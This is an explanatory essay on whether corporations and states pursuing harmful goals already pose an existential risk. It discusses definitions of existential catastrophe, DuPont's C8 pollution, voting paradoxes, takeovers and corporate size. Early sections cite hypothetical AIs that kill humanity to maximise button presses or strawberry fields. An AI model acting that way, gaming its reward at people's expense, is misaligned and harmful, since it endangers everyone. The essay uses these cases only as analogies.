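# Whether harmful human intent, such as a powerful corporation's, is already an existential risk without AI

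## The claim and what counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Much of the public argument about such risks concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers answer that humanity has faced a danger of this size for far longer from companies, industries and governments that pursue harmful goals, have the power to achieve them, and escape correction. If these writers are right, AI is not the main threat, or is only the newest form of an old one.

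Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote an AI textbook used in most universities, illustrated the claim by telling John Thornhill of the Financial Times to "think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system", in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted. In Russell's description, society gave the industry one fixed objective, profit. Its components are human beings, but it works as a machine, and it has "outwitted the rest of the human race". He even called it a sort of superintelligence, which usually means a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all tasks that matter. Russell was criticising shareholder capitalism, in which corporations have the goal of maximising returns and other things people care about, such as the environment, are left out.

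Thornhill's article presents human extinction as a possible result of failing to control AI, and Russell as one of the few people in the field raising the alarm. Russell uses the oil companies to illustrate what a badly chosen objective does, not to play down the risk from AI. Other writers have drawn the same comparison and concluded that the alarm about AI is misplaced.

### Where the claim came from

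By 2013, Tim Maly had compared corporations to a dangerous AI in Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. Maly had been reading about a hypothetical AI whose builders press a button whenever it answers correctly. Eventually the AI works out that the surest way to get button presses is to kill all the humans and set up a faster way of pressing. Maly responded that "we already have one of those". Maly granted that profit-seeking firms have added a lot of value to the world, but argued that in many important cases their pursuit of profit harms people, and that firms are very good at getting what they need. Maly suggested that profit may have closely matched human welfare for a long time without being the same thing, until firms grew strong enough to reshape the planet to suit themselves, and attached "about a million caveats" to this. Although the post starts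 from an extinction scenario, it asserts only serious harm that American politics seems unable to stop.

Three fuller versions appeared in late 2017, and Jeremy Lent's was the boldest. In Common Dreams' *AI Has Already Taken Over. It's Called the Corporation*, Lent wrote that the corporation has no intrinsic interest in human welfare, cannot go to prison, is in theory immortal, and is "well on its way to devouring both humanity and the earth". Lent seriously calls this an existential threat, but most of the harms in the article are smaller, such as ExxonMobil's concealment of what it knew about the climate, Nestlé's purchases of rural groundwater, and a US cabinet full of former executives. The article comes closest to describing how civilisation could end when it cites an estimate, credited to unnamed UN officials, that the world's topsoil can support only about sixty more years of harvests.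 Lent does not explain how this would lead to extinction. Lent's remedies, such as corporate charters that oblige firms to serve people and the planet as well as profit, also assume that governments can still act.

Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, was more cautious. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he discussed Elon Musk's story of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang suggested that technologists believe such stories because they already know companies that behave this way. His central point, extracted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses of future AI* (2022), is that the people who run corporations are presumably capable of asking whether they are doing the right thing, but capitalism does not reward them for asking. Chiang doubted that a superintelligent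 AI was a real threat and worried far more about the concentrated power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, though he did not predict that these firms would cause human extinction. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) soon replied that resembling something that already exists does not make a technology impossible, since fusion plants resemble stars and nobody concludes from this that fusion power will never exist.

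The novelist Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Germany. He argues that whatever a company sells, it has to bring in revenue or a bigger company will take it over. The largest harm he counts is about 1.25 million road deaths a year, a World Health Organization figure, which he attributes to the car industry together with oil companies, road builders and insurers. He adds the capture of democratic politics, and firms that would "cook the planet" for shareholder returns. The road deaths rival those of the First World War, as he points out, and they continue every year, but they fall far short of ending humanity.

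Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk, writes about extinction. In a BBC article on what he calls "agents of doom", he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power", as quoted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. *Who shapes global risk?* (Jehn, 2026) summarises the reasoning. No individual can build a nuclear arsenal, and no individual's habits noticeably change the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Only very large actors can do such things, namely the military-industrial complexes of several countries, the fossil fuel industry and the big technology firms. They keep the profits while the public bears the risk. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) adds that the same actors have led the resistance to controls.

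Kemp's list, unlike Lent's and Chiang's, includes states and the developers of AI. Kemp therefore makes AI part of the case against powerful institutions, while Chiang sets it aside.

### Existential and global catastrophe

Whether road deaths, captured parliaments or a hotter planet count as existential risks alongside extinction depends on what "existential" means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its standard meaning in this field. His *Existential Risks* (2002) divided disasters into endurable ones, which people recover from or find ways to cope with, and terminal ones. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for a good future. Such a risk must affect all or almost all future generations,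 either killing them or drastically and permanently reducing their quality of life.

Another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, sorted the possible outcomes by what humanity would be locked into. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, names three:

- *Extinction*: a world without humans.
- *Unrecoverable collapse*: a world without civilisation. Interviewed by Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, Ord described survivors of an environmental ruin who can never rebuild and live as foragers from then on.
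- *Unrecoverable dystopia*: a world whose civilisation is intact but fixed in a terrible form. Ord's example is "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and its subjects have no way out.

An existential catastrophe is any of these three. A global catastrophe harms a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. Researchers set different minimums for that share. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, mention a loss of 10% of human life as a typical figure and note that most definitions include the Black Death.

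A disaster can kill hundreds of millions of people without being an existential catastrophe. Suppose that a pandemic killed one person in ten today. More than 800 million people would die, around ten times the toll of the Second World War. Some 7.5 billion would remain, roughly the world's population in the mid-2010s, with their cities, farms and libraries intact. If they recovered, even over a century or two, the pandemic would be the worst disaster in recorded history but not an existential catastrophe. Bostrom similarly observes that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely show on a graph of world population over the last century.

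Bostrom supports this high bar by quoting the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because the surviving 1% could begin again on a planet that will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. Bostrom expects that people would probably rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilisation. He thinks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain why recovery would fail, which Lent, Chiang and Stross don't do.

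A disaster that is not itself existential can still make an existential catastrophe more likely. Ord calls this a risk factor and gives great-power war as an example. He estimates that ruling out such a war would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. An industry could also greatly increase existential risk in this indirect way, even if it could not cause an existential catastrophe by itself.

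### Whose idea of a good future?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think these definitions build in the values of a small group. They argue that Bostrom's idea of humanity's potential rests on three uncommon beliefs: that humans should try to become something more than human, that the best world is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the far future should dominate present choices. They note that, in Bostrom's classification, humanity fails if it never reaches "technological maturity", the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. A billion years of fair and sustainable life at roughly today's technical level would then count as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction in a nuclear war, and few people outside the field would agree with that.

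Ord tries to stay neutral by leaving "potential" undefined. He proposes that humanity first reduce the risks and then reflect at length on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can reduce threats to something still undefined, and that calling any society a dystopia already involves a value judgement.

Bostrom concedes that the concept of existential risk is partly a matter of values, because he treats extinction and permanent stagnation as descriptive categories but a "flawed" future as an evaluative one. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion still unclear and asks, among other things, whether it should refer to a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. On an expected-value definition, an event that made a terrible future much more likely could be an existential catastrophe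 on the day it happened, before anyone had died and even if that future never came. That definition would make it much easier to argue that an industry had caused an existential catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp would rather study the probability of extinction and of global catastrophe as scientific questions, and debate good and bad futures separately. If everyone did this, complaints that corporate power keeps humanity from flourishing as fully as it could would count as political arguments, not as evidence of existential risk. The claim would be easier to support for global catastrophe, where the damage need not be permanent. Kemp also holds that no single hazard is an existential risk, because extinction would come from several hazards hitting a vulnerable society. Researchers would therefore ask how much the oil industry adds to the total risk, rather than whether it is an existential risk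 by itself.

The objection is strong against technological maturity but weak against extinction, which Cremer and Kemp themselves think people are likely to agree is bad. They also suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, and Ord's "world in chains" is an obvious candidate. Extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent enslavement are enough to test the claim, and people don't have to value space travel or posthuman minds to consider these outcomes bad.

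### Three readings of the claim

The claim that harmful human intent is already an existential risk can mean at least three things, and people often use evidence for one to support another.

On the narrowest reading, **a company alone could cause an existential catastrophe**. Lent in effect argues this. It is the hardest version to defend, because the company would need the physical means to destroy civilisation or the political means to rule it forever.

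A broader reading holds that **some human institution, including a government, could cause an existential catastrophe**. This claim is easier to support because governments own the nuclear weapons. Jehn notes that the United States and Russia hold almost 90% of them, and that an American president can order a strike without anyone else's consent. But this evidence is about states and doesn't support the idea that a company like ExxonMobil or Amazon could end the world.

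The broadest reading of the claim is that **human intent is the root cause of most existential risk, whatever the tool**. Bostrom and Ord both come close to agreeing, since they expect most of the danger over the next century to come from human activity and only a little from natural events such as asteroids and volcanoes. But human activity includes accidents and side effects that nobody intended. This reading also covers AI, which companies build for reasons of their own, so accepting it is no reason to worry less about AI.

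### Four steps

Whichever reading one takes, an existential catastrophe has to come about through a chain of four steps:

1. **A harmful goal.** Someone acts on misaligned intent, meaning a goal whose serious pursuit harms people in general. Malice is not necessary. Jehn thinks the big institutions probably have no wish to ruin the world and accept the risk for profit and under pressure from competitors.
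2. **Enough power.** The person or organisation can act on the goal at a scale that reaches all of humanity. Jehn reports that a literature search by Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) found no violent group with both the will to destroy the world and the means.
3. **Failed correction.** Courts, voters, regulators, rivals, rebels or foreign powers do not stop the harm in time.
4. **A fatal or permanent loss.** The harm ends in extinction, or in a collapse or dystopia that nobody can ever reverse.

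The claim fails if any one step fails. The chance of catastrophe by this route is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given the steps before it. In an invented example, a harmful goal is certain, sufficient power and failed correction each have a chance of one half, and the chance of a permanent loss after those steps is 2%. The total is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or half of one percent. Further proof of corporate greed would not change this total, because the chance of a harmful goal is already 1. Even if sufficient power and failed correction were also certain, the total would be 2%.

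Stross's example of the car industry fits only part of the chain. The industry pursues sales even though cars kill a terrible number of people, and it has had the power to reshape cities and laws. Correction has partly worked, since Stross himself credits government regulation for seat belts and crumple zones. The example fails completely at the last step, because a society can survive many road deaths every year. The fossil fuel industry is a harder case because the dispute there is over whether the physical damage could ever be fatal or permanent.

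A dystopia becomes unrecoverable only if every later attempt to end it fails, while extinction requires only one failure. As Ord told Fitch, people usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe leaves nobody to learn from the error.

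## How an organisation comes to pursue harmful goals

An organisation can pursue a harmful goal even if nobody in it wants to hurt anyone. It may ignore the harm it does to outsiders because stopping would cost money, or its way of making decisions may override what most of its members or owners think is right. Sometimes the person in charge does want to hurt people, or believes in a cause that seems to require it. The evidence is best for indifference to outsiders, because lawsuits forced one of America's most respected companies to hand over thousands of internal documents.

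### Profit and external costs

An external cost is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. A factory that empties its waste into a river saves the price of treating it, and people downstream pay with their health. If the owners care only about profit, the neighbours' losses matter to them only when a court or a regulator makes the company pay. Before polluting, such a company would compare two sums:

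*cost of abatement* versus *probability of liability × size of the liability*

Abatement means anything that reduces the pollution, such as a filter or an incinerator. The company pollutes if abatement costs more than the damages and fines it expects to pay. The harm to the neighbours affects the decision only through those payments.

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) worked through this comparison for DuPont, which used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon. From 1951 to 2013 DuPont released C8 into the air, ground and water around its plant in West Virginia. By the end of the 1970s its scientists knew that the chemical was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981 the company monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled C8 while pregnant, and two of the babies had birth defects of the eyes and nostrils.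 DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit but told neither the authorities nor the neighbours.

In 1984 DuPont found C8 in the local tap water, and the heads of its business units met to decide what to do. They could stop using C8, keep using it and install an incinerator, or keep using it and change nothing. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to change nothing. The company then more than doubled production.

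A memo from the meeting put the incinerator at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales convert this to a present value of $18.8 million, meaning the sum that would have covered all those payments if DuPont had set it aside in 1984. For the liability, they assume that the managers could foresee every legal sanction the company would actually pay. Between 1997 and 2017 these came to more than $1.1 billion, including $670 million to settle about 3,500 lawsuits. But a payment decades away counts for little today. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth only about $31 million in 1984, and all the sanctions together about $100 million. So DuPont would save money by polluting as long as

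$18.8 million > *p* × $100 million,

where *p* is the probability of liability. The two sides are equal when *p* is about 19%. With a 10% chance of liability, the expected cost of polluting was $10 million and the incinerator was a bad investment. With a 50% chance the expected cost was $50 million and the incinerator was a bargain. Giving up C8 altogether would have cost about $1.1 billion in lost profits, so even certain liability would not have made that worthwhile.

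Shapira and Zingales put the harm to society at $369 million, nearly twenty times the cost of the incinerator. They kept the estimate conservative by counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and leaving out all environmental damage.

Nobody knows what probability the managers had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been below 19%, because DuPont paid only after four unlikely events. First, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took a local farming family's case. Second, managers wrote candid emails without realising that the company's servers kept them. Third, West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a hazardous substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Fourth, the lawyers spent settlement money on a huge health study instead of sharing it all out. If the events were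 independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because almost any real sequence of events seems improbable once someone lists enough of its steps. A leak or a different lawsuit might also have exposed the company. The record of enforcement is better evidence. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered a partial amnesty in 1991, companies sent in 11,000 reports of chemical risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Evidently many firms had been withholding such information, and a manager in 1984 had good reason to think that DuPont could do the same. Shapira and Zingales conclude that polluting "may very well have been" the best choice for shareholders.

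DuPont is a single case, so it can't show how often this happens, and economists disagree about that. In a 2022 survey of leading financial economists, cited by Shapira and Zingales, 47% denied that maximising profit creates large external costs and 30% said that it does. But Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because it seemed an unlikely offender, a rich old firm with a good name to protect. They found no clear evidence that its executives consciously decided to harm anyone. The executives were unsure how dangerous C8 was and preferred not to find out. When company scientists asked in 1991 for money to study its effects further, the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

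### A board that overrules its own members

DuPont's executives made the decision themselves, but some philosophers argue that an organisation can also reach a decision that most of its decision-makers reject. They call such an organisation a group agent, meaning that it forms and acts on its own goals and judgements, which may differ from its members'. List (2021) says that corporations, courts and states can all be group agents.

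The main argument for this view is a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) presents it with panels of judges and a workers' meeting, but it applies equally to a company board. Suppose three directors must decide whether their company should keep making a pesticide. They agree to continue if the evidence of harm is inconclusive *and* stopping would endanger the business, and otherwise to stop. They vote as follows.

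| Director | Is the evidence inconclusive? | Would stopping endanger the business? | Should we continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each director reasons correctly, but the result depends on which questions the chair puts to a vote. If the directors vote on each of the two conditions for continuing and the chair then applies the rule, the company keeps making the pesticide, although two of the three directors think it should stop. If they vote only on whether to continue, the company stops, even though each condition for continuing has majority support.

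Pettit argues that a group can't always follow its members' views on every question and also be consistent. List and Pettit's impossibility theorem shows, roughly, that no voting rule that treats all members and all questions alike can guarantee consistent group judgements for every combination of individual views. Pettit thinks many organisations choose consistency over following their members' views on every question. The conflict is easy to miss when the votes are far apart in time. A board might decide in March that the evidence is inconclusive and in October that the business depends on the pesticide, and by the end of the year continuing would look like existing policy.

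However, the dilemma doesn't push organisations towards harm in particular, and it can make a group more careful than its members. In one of Pettit's examples, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. All of them vote against it, but majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the protection works and that they can bear the loss. If the group follows those majorities, it buys the protection anyway.

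Directors can also anticipate the problem. If A wants production to stop, A can vote that the evidence is conclusive, which changes the majority on that question and therefore the decision. There is also little evidence from real institutions. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tested the idea on a court by comparing how strongly later cases followed reasons supported by most of the judges with how strongly they followed reasons supported by only a minority. It found no gap between the group's attitudes and those of its members. The discursive dilemma shows that decent directors don't guarantee a decent company, but there is little evidence that it explains much of the harm companies do.

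### Amoral drift

The owners of a company can also lose control of its morals by selling it. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, start from the fact that most shareholders are ordinary people. Many of them pay extra for an electric car or fair-trade coffee, so it is odd for their companies to be run only for money. Hart and Zingales suggest that people consider harm to others only when they feel responsible for the decision that causes it.

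In their numerical example, a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to other people. Society is better off with the clean method, which is worth $100 against $90. How a shareholder votes depends on how much weight, from 0 to 1, they give to the damage. They will vote for the clean method if

$100 > $150 − (weight × $60),

which requires a weight above five sixths. Suppose that most shareholders care this much, so the company is clean and its shares are worth $100 in total. A bidder who cares only about money now offers $120 for all the shares. The bidder adds that if the takeover succeeds, anyone who refused to sell will have to accept a price equivalent to $110.

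Each shareholder owns too little to affect the result. If the bid succeeds, selling brings in more than holding out. If it fails, a shareholder who sold at the higher price can buy the shares back at the lower one. Selling is better either way, and nobody feels responsible because no single sale decides the outcome. Everyone sells, the bidder switches to the dirty method, and the company makes $150 for an owner who paid $120. Most of the old shareholders would have voted against this if they had been given a vote.

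A rich person with a conscience can't profitably reverse the process. Buying the dirty company would cost at least $150 and cleaning it up would leave it worth $100, a loss of at least $50. Because takeovers are profitable only when they make a company dirtier, Hart and Zingales expect "amoral drift", in which companies with many small shareholders come to ignore the harm they do.

They also say that this kind of takeover is now rare in the United States. Court decisions in Delaware have made it difficult to punish shareholders who hold out, and common takeover defences in effect force a bidder to win a vote. The drift may continue because directors and fund managers believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. Martin Shkreli, whose company Turing raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, said that Delaware law required him to get shareholders as much money as possible,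 though Hart and Zingales think he was wrong about the law.

Shareholders can push back when they have a say. Hart and Zingales describe a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues in *The New Corporate Governance*, some of which may lower a company's market value. The original result also depends on how shareholders think about right and wrong. According to ProMarket, companies drift if shareholders judge an action only by its consequences, because one person's decision to sell has almost no effect. Shareholders who follow Kant and act only as they would want everyone to act could refuse to sell.

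The theory gives some reason for hope about the worst harms, because the more damage a company does for each dollar of extra profit, the less its owners have to care about other people before they would vote to stop it. DuPont saved $18.8 million by doing without the incinerator and did at least $369 million of damage. Even without the threat of lawsuits, a DuPont shareholder who valued a dollar of the neighbours' losses at just over five cents would have voted for the incinerator. But the executives decided without asking the shareholders, who had no way of knowing about the tap water.

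### Leaders who mean harm

People who want others to suffer also run organisations. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) is about people who score very high on at least some of four "dark" traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (callousness and lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). Althaus and Baumann believe that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had such personalities. Stalin, for example, gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims.

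Althaus and Baumann give two reasons why malevolent people might rise to power. They tend to want power more than others do, and where the rule of law has broken down, anyone unwilling to betray or kill rivals is at a disadvantage. When a leader rules without checks, their personality can greatly affect how much harm they do. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm.

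The data on leaders' dark traits are weak. Psychologists mostly measure these traits with interviews and questionnaires, and a clever manipulator can lie in both. Studies of psychopaths often use prisoners, so they miss psychopaths who were never caught. Historians have to judge dead dictators by what they did, and Althaus and Baumann admit that people probably notice dark traits more readily in leaders who caused great harm. This makes it hard to tell how much of the harm the traits explain.

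On living leaders, Althaus and Baumann point to several studies of people in business, politics and the military, but say only that people with dark traits "might even be overrepresented". They also cite a study by Gallagher and Allen (2014), which found that American presidents with higher scores for altruism were less likely to use military force. That result fits their argument but is based on a small number of presidents. Althaus and Baumann themselves call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen dangers such as great-power war "fairly weak".

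A later essay, *What is malevolence?*, predicts more confidently that powerful people are substantially more likely than the general population to behave malevolently, partly because malevolence is associated with gaining and keeping power. However, its definition of malevolence is broad enough to include people who merely fail to value the well-being of others, such as an executive who never thinks about the neighbours. Finding many such people in boardrooms would support the case about indifference, but wouldn't show that sadists run companies.

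A leader can also kill millions out of conviction. Althaus later named ideological fanaticism, alongside malevolence, as a source of misaligned human goals. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay he co-wrote, defines it by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. The essay attributes eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 largely to fanaticism, including the Holocaust and the Taiping Rebellion in China. By its count, fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of all deaths from mass violence in that period, about 174 million, and non-fanatical actors for 16%, about 40 million.

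Althaus and his co-authors say that they aren't historians and that many of their classifications are debatable. Their category of fanaticism can certainly be stretched. Commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a sociology doctoral student objected that respectable governments, convinced of their own reasonableness, also cause mass death, citing Western support for the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66. One of the co-authors agreed that the United States shared the blame, but attributed this to fanatical anti-communism. If the category can include American foreign policy as well as the Nazi party, it is less surprising that fanaticism accounts for most of the deaths.

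A bigger problem with using these figures to compare fanaticism with indifference is that the essay counts only intentional killing, because its subject is what people ultimately want. It leaves out accidental famines and other unintended deaths, including those from pollution and dangerous products. At 1.25 million a year, the road deaths in Stross's example would pass the 40 million killed by non-fanatical violence in about 32 years.

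The Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, is the closest thing to a company on the list of ten atrocities. Althaus and his co-authors attribute the atrocity there mainly to greed, with colonial racism as a contributing cause. Leopold caused death on that scale without a fanatical ideology, though he had the powers of a government.

### Is indifference enough?

Very few organisations aim at mass death, and the violent groups that do want to kill everyone have so far lacked the means. If companies and governments threaten humanity's future, most of them must do so through indifference. Indifference is clearly enough to cause harm short of that, as it did when DuPont contaminated people's drinking water.

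It is less clear that indifference could lead an organisation to destroy everyone. A company's staff, directors and owners are human beings who would refuse an order to kill themselves and their children, and no profit would be any use to them if they obeyed. This argument is good where the danger is sudden and obvious. Even DuPont moved its female workers away from C8 once it had evidence that the chemical might harm their babies.

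When harm builds up over decades through many people's decisions, it never appears as an order to destroy anyone. At DuPont, scientists had the results of the animal tests and the medical staff knew about the babies. The memo on the 1984 meeting left out key details and recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard. The business heads weighed a very profitable product against an uncertain risk. Some of the employees who collected tap water for the tests took it from their own homes, so the danger extended to the company's own staff. By the time newspapers reported the story, the people responsible had died, retired or gone unmentioned.

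Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when a group causes great harm but its members' individual shares of the blame don't add up to it. List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) argues that holding the organisation itself responsible could close some of these gaps, and that this supports making companies liable in civil and even criminal law. But liability that arrives thirty years late deters little, as the DuPont figures show.

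Longer delays further weaken the deterrent effect of liability. At the 9.8% rate used for DuPont, a liability of a trillion dollars due in a hundred years would be worth about $87 million today. Damages for human extinction would never come due, because nobody would be left to sue. A company that strictly followed the profit calculation would therefore ignore a small risk of extinction in the distant future unless it also expected to pay for some lesser harm along the way. The people inside the company would stop it because they care about their grandchildren, but they can do so only if they understand what their own small part of the work is leading to.

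Indifference can thus plausibly cause slow, scattered and disputed harm. Sudden destruction is a much less plausible result, because someone would have to order it and others would have to obey. Slow harm also gives outsiders years to notice. In West Virginia, a family of farmers noticed after their cattle drank from a creek near a DuPont landfill and died.

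## How much of the world economy one company or industry can control

DuPont had enough power to contaminate the drinking water around its plant and stay silent about it for decades. Ruining humanity's future would take far more power. An industry could seek that power by trying to control the whole world economy, so that nobody could produce or trade without its consent.

### What the industry would have to do

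To control much of the world economy, an industry would need to hold something that everyone needs and nobody else can supply. Oil producers have come closest. Few countries could manage without oil for a month, but over ten years they can drill elsewhere, burn less or switch to machines that don't need it. Withholding an input therefore gives an industry the most power at first, and less the longer it continues.

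The industry's members would also have to stop competing with each other. Suppose ten equal producers agree to sell only 8 units each, which keeps the price at $100. A unit costs $40 to make, so each producer earns 8 × $60 = $480. If one of them secretly sells 10 units, the price falls to $97 and that producer earns 10 × $57 = $570, while the other nine earn $456 each. All ten have the same incentive to cheat, but if they all sell 10 units, the price falls to $70 and each earns only $300.

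A company can remove existing competition by buying up its rivals, but a monopoly's high prices attract newcomers. De Grauwe and Camerman (2002) argue in *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?* that a monopolist can't easily keep newcomers out except by bribing politicians to pass laws against them. This gives very successful companies a reason to invest in political power.

An industry that buys a law still depends on police and courts to enforce it, and they answer to a government that can change its mind. To rule, the industry would have to command the armed forces itself or make governments too dependent on it to act. Money isn't always the obstacle to seizing power. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, mentions that sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. But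 such small forces win when the rest of the army stands aside, and mature democracies almost never have coups. To control the world, an industry would have to succeed in every major military power, including all nine countries with nuclear weapons.

A company or industry that gained such control would have to outlast the reaction. Customers would look for substitutes, and governments could tax it, break it up, nationalise it or invade. Its own workers could strike or leak its plans, and it would need many of them. Amazon needs about 1.5 million people to run it.

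### How big the biggest companies are

Popular comparisons make companies look as large as countries by setting a company's market value against a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Market value is what investors would pay for all of a company's future profits, while GDP is what a country produces in a single year. Fortune (2026) wrote that the chip maker Nvidia would be the world's fourth-largest economy if it were a country, because its shares were worth more than Japan's GDP, though Fortune acknowledged that the two measures differ.

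Comparing a company's sales with GDP is a subtler mistake. De Grauwe and Camerman explain it with a steel company that sells wire to a tyre maker, which sells tyres to a car maker, which sells cars to the public. Adding up the three companies' sales counts the wire three times. GDP counts it once, because it includes only each producer's value added, meaning sales minus whatever the producer bought from other firms. Value added can also be calculated from the other direction:

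*value added* = *wages* + *depreciation* + *profit before tax*

In 2000 General Motors had sales of $185 billion but a value added of $42 billion.

De Grauwe and Camerman were answering a popular claim that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were companies. Measuring companies by value added, they counted 37, of which only Walmart and Exxon made the top fifty. The American economy was about 146 times as large as Walmart. The ranking is rough because few companies published enough data, and they estimated the rest from typical ratios of value added to sales. One of the 37 was the energy trader Enron, which had counted the full value of its trades as revenue and had gone bankrupt the month before the paper appeared.

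Amazon is a good company to repeat the calculation with, because it has just replaced Walmart at the top of Fortune's *Global 500* (2026), a ranking by revenue. Amazon (2026) reported sales of $716.9 billion for 2025. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output that year at $118.2 trillion, so Amazon's sales equalled 0.61% of it. For value added, Amazon reported $80.0 billion in operating profit and $65.8 billion in depreciation and similar charges. Operating profit is the better figure here because Amazon's profit before tax also included large paper gains on investments, which aren't production. The company's results don't give total wages. If its 1.5 million workers cost an average of $60,000 each, which is an assumption, the wage bill was $90 billion and the sum is

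$80.0 billion + $65.8 billion + $90 billion ≈ $236 billion,

or 0.20% of world output. An average of $100,000 would raise the share only to 0.25%.

One way to check this without guessing wages is to subtract Amazon's "cost of sales" from its sales. That cost was $356.4 billion, and according to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* it is mostly the price of the goods Amazon resells, plus shipping. The remainder is $360.5 billion, or 0.31% of world output. This is probably too high, since Amazon also buys electricity, advertising and much else out of that money, though the subtraction also removes the pay of its own delivery staff, which is part of the shipping cost. Canback's *Comparing Country and Company Size* also ranks Amazon as the largest American company by value added, and would place it 63rd among the world's countries, just above Finland.

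80,000 Hours states that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. It bases this on Walmart's revenue of $680 billion, about 0.6% of a world total of $110 trillion. Walmart (2026) reports revenue of $713 billion for its latest financial year, still about 0.6%. Revenue overstates Walmart's share of the economy, so its actual share is even further below 1%.

Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, shows how misleading sales can be. It earned $446 billion from sales in 2025, much less than Amazon, but it pumps its main product out of the ground instead of buying it from someone else. Its value added lies between $212 billion and $324 billion. The lower figure is its profit before tax and depreciation, without wages added back, and the higher figure is its sales minus purchases.

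| Company, 2025 | Sales as a share of world output | Value added as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.61% | about 0.20% |
| Saudi Aramco | 0.38% | 0.18% to 0.27% |

Value added can understate how many people a company controls. In *Factoid watch*, Quiggin (2003) objected to De Grauwe and Camerman's method because many multinationals have "tied" subcontractors who depend on them almost completely. Purchases from these subcontractors count towards the company's sales but not its value added. The objection applies to Amazon, and even Amazon's sales include only its commissions and fees on goods that independent merchants sell on its site, not the full price. But counting everything Amazon buys from its suppliers as its own output would only raise its share back to the sales figure of 0.61%. 80,000 Hours suggests that an actor would have to start with more than half of world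 GDP to outgrow the rest of the world. By value added, Amazon's share of the world economy would have to grow about 250-fold to reach half.

The 500 companies in Fortune's ranking had combined revenue of $43.1 trillion, more than a third of world GDP. De Grauwe and Camerman found that value added was about 25% of sales in industrial companies and 35% in service companies. If those ratios still hold, the 500 companies produce 9% to 13% of world output. They include direct competitors from many countries, and some are state-owned, so they would find it very hard to act together.

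A company also can't spend most of its revenue on gaining power. Vimal (2026) reported in *Walmart revenue rises by 4.7% in fiscal 2026* that Walmart's operating profit was $29.8 billion. Most of the rest of its revenue goes to suppliers and staff, who would stop working if Walmart stopped paying them. The United States spends roughly thirty times Walmart's operating profit on its armed forces every year.

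De Grauwe and Camerman warn that size is different from power, which is much harder to measure. As an indirect test of power, they looked at how long companies stay among the largest, because a company needs time to build political connections. Only about half of the 50 largest industrial companies of 1980 were still in the top 50 in 2000.

### Who controls the companies

Competing companies could act together if they had the same owners. In the example of the ten producers, a producer that cheats gains $90, but total profits fall from $4,800 to $4,674. A shareholder with an equal stake in all ten would lose money from the cheating and would want it to stop.

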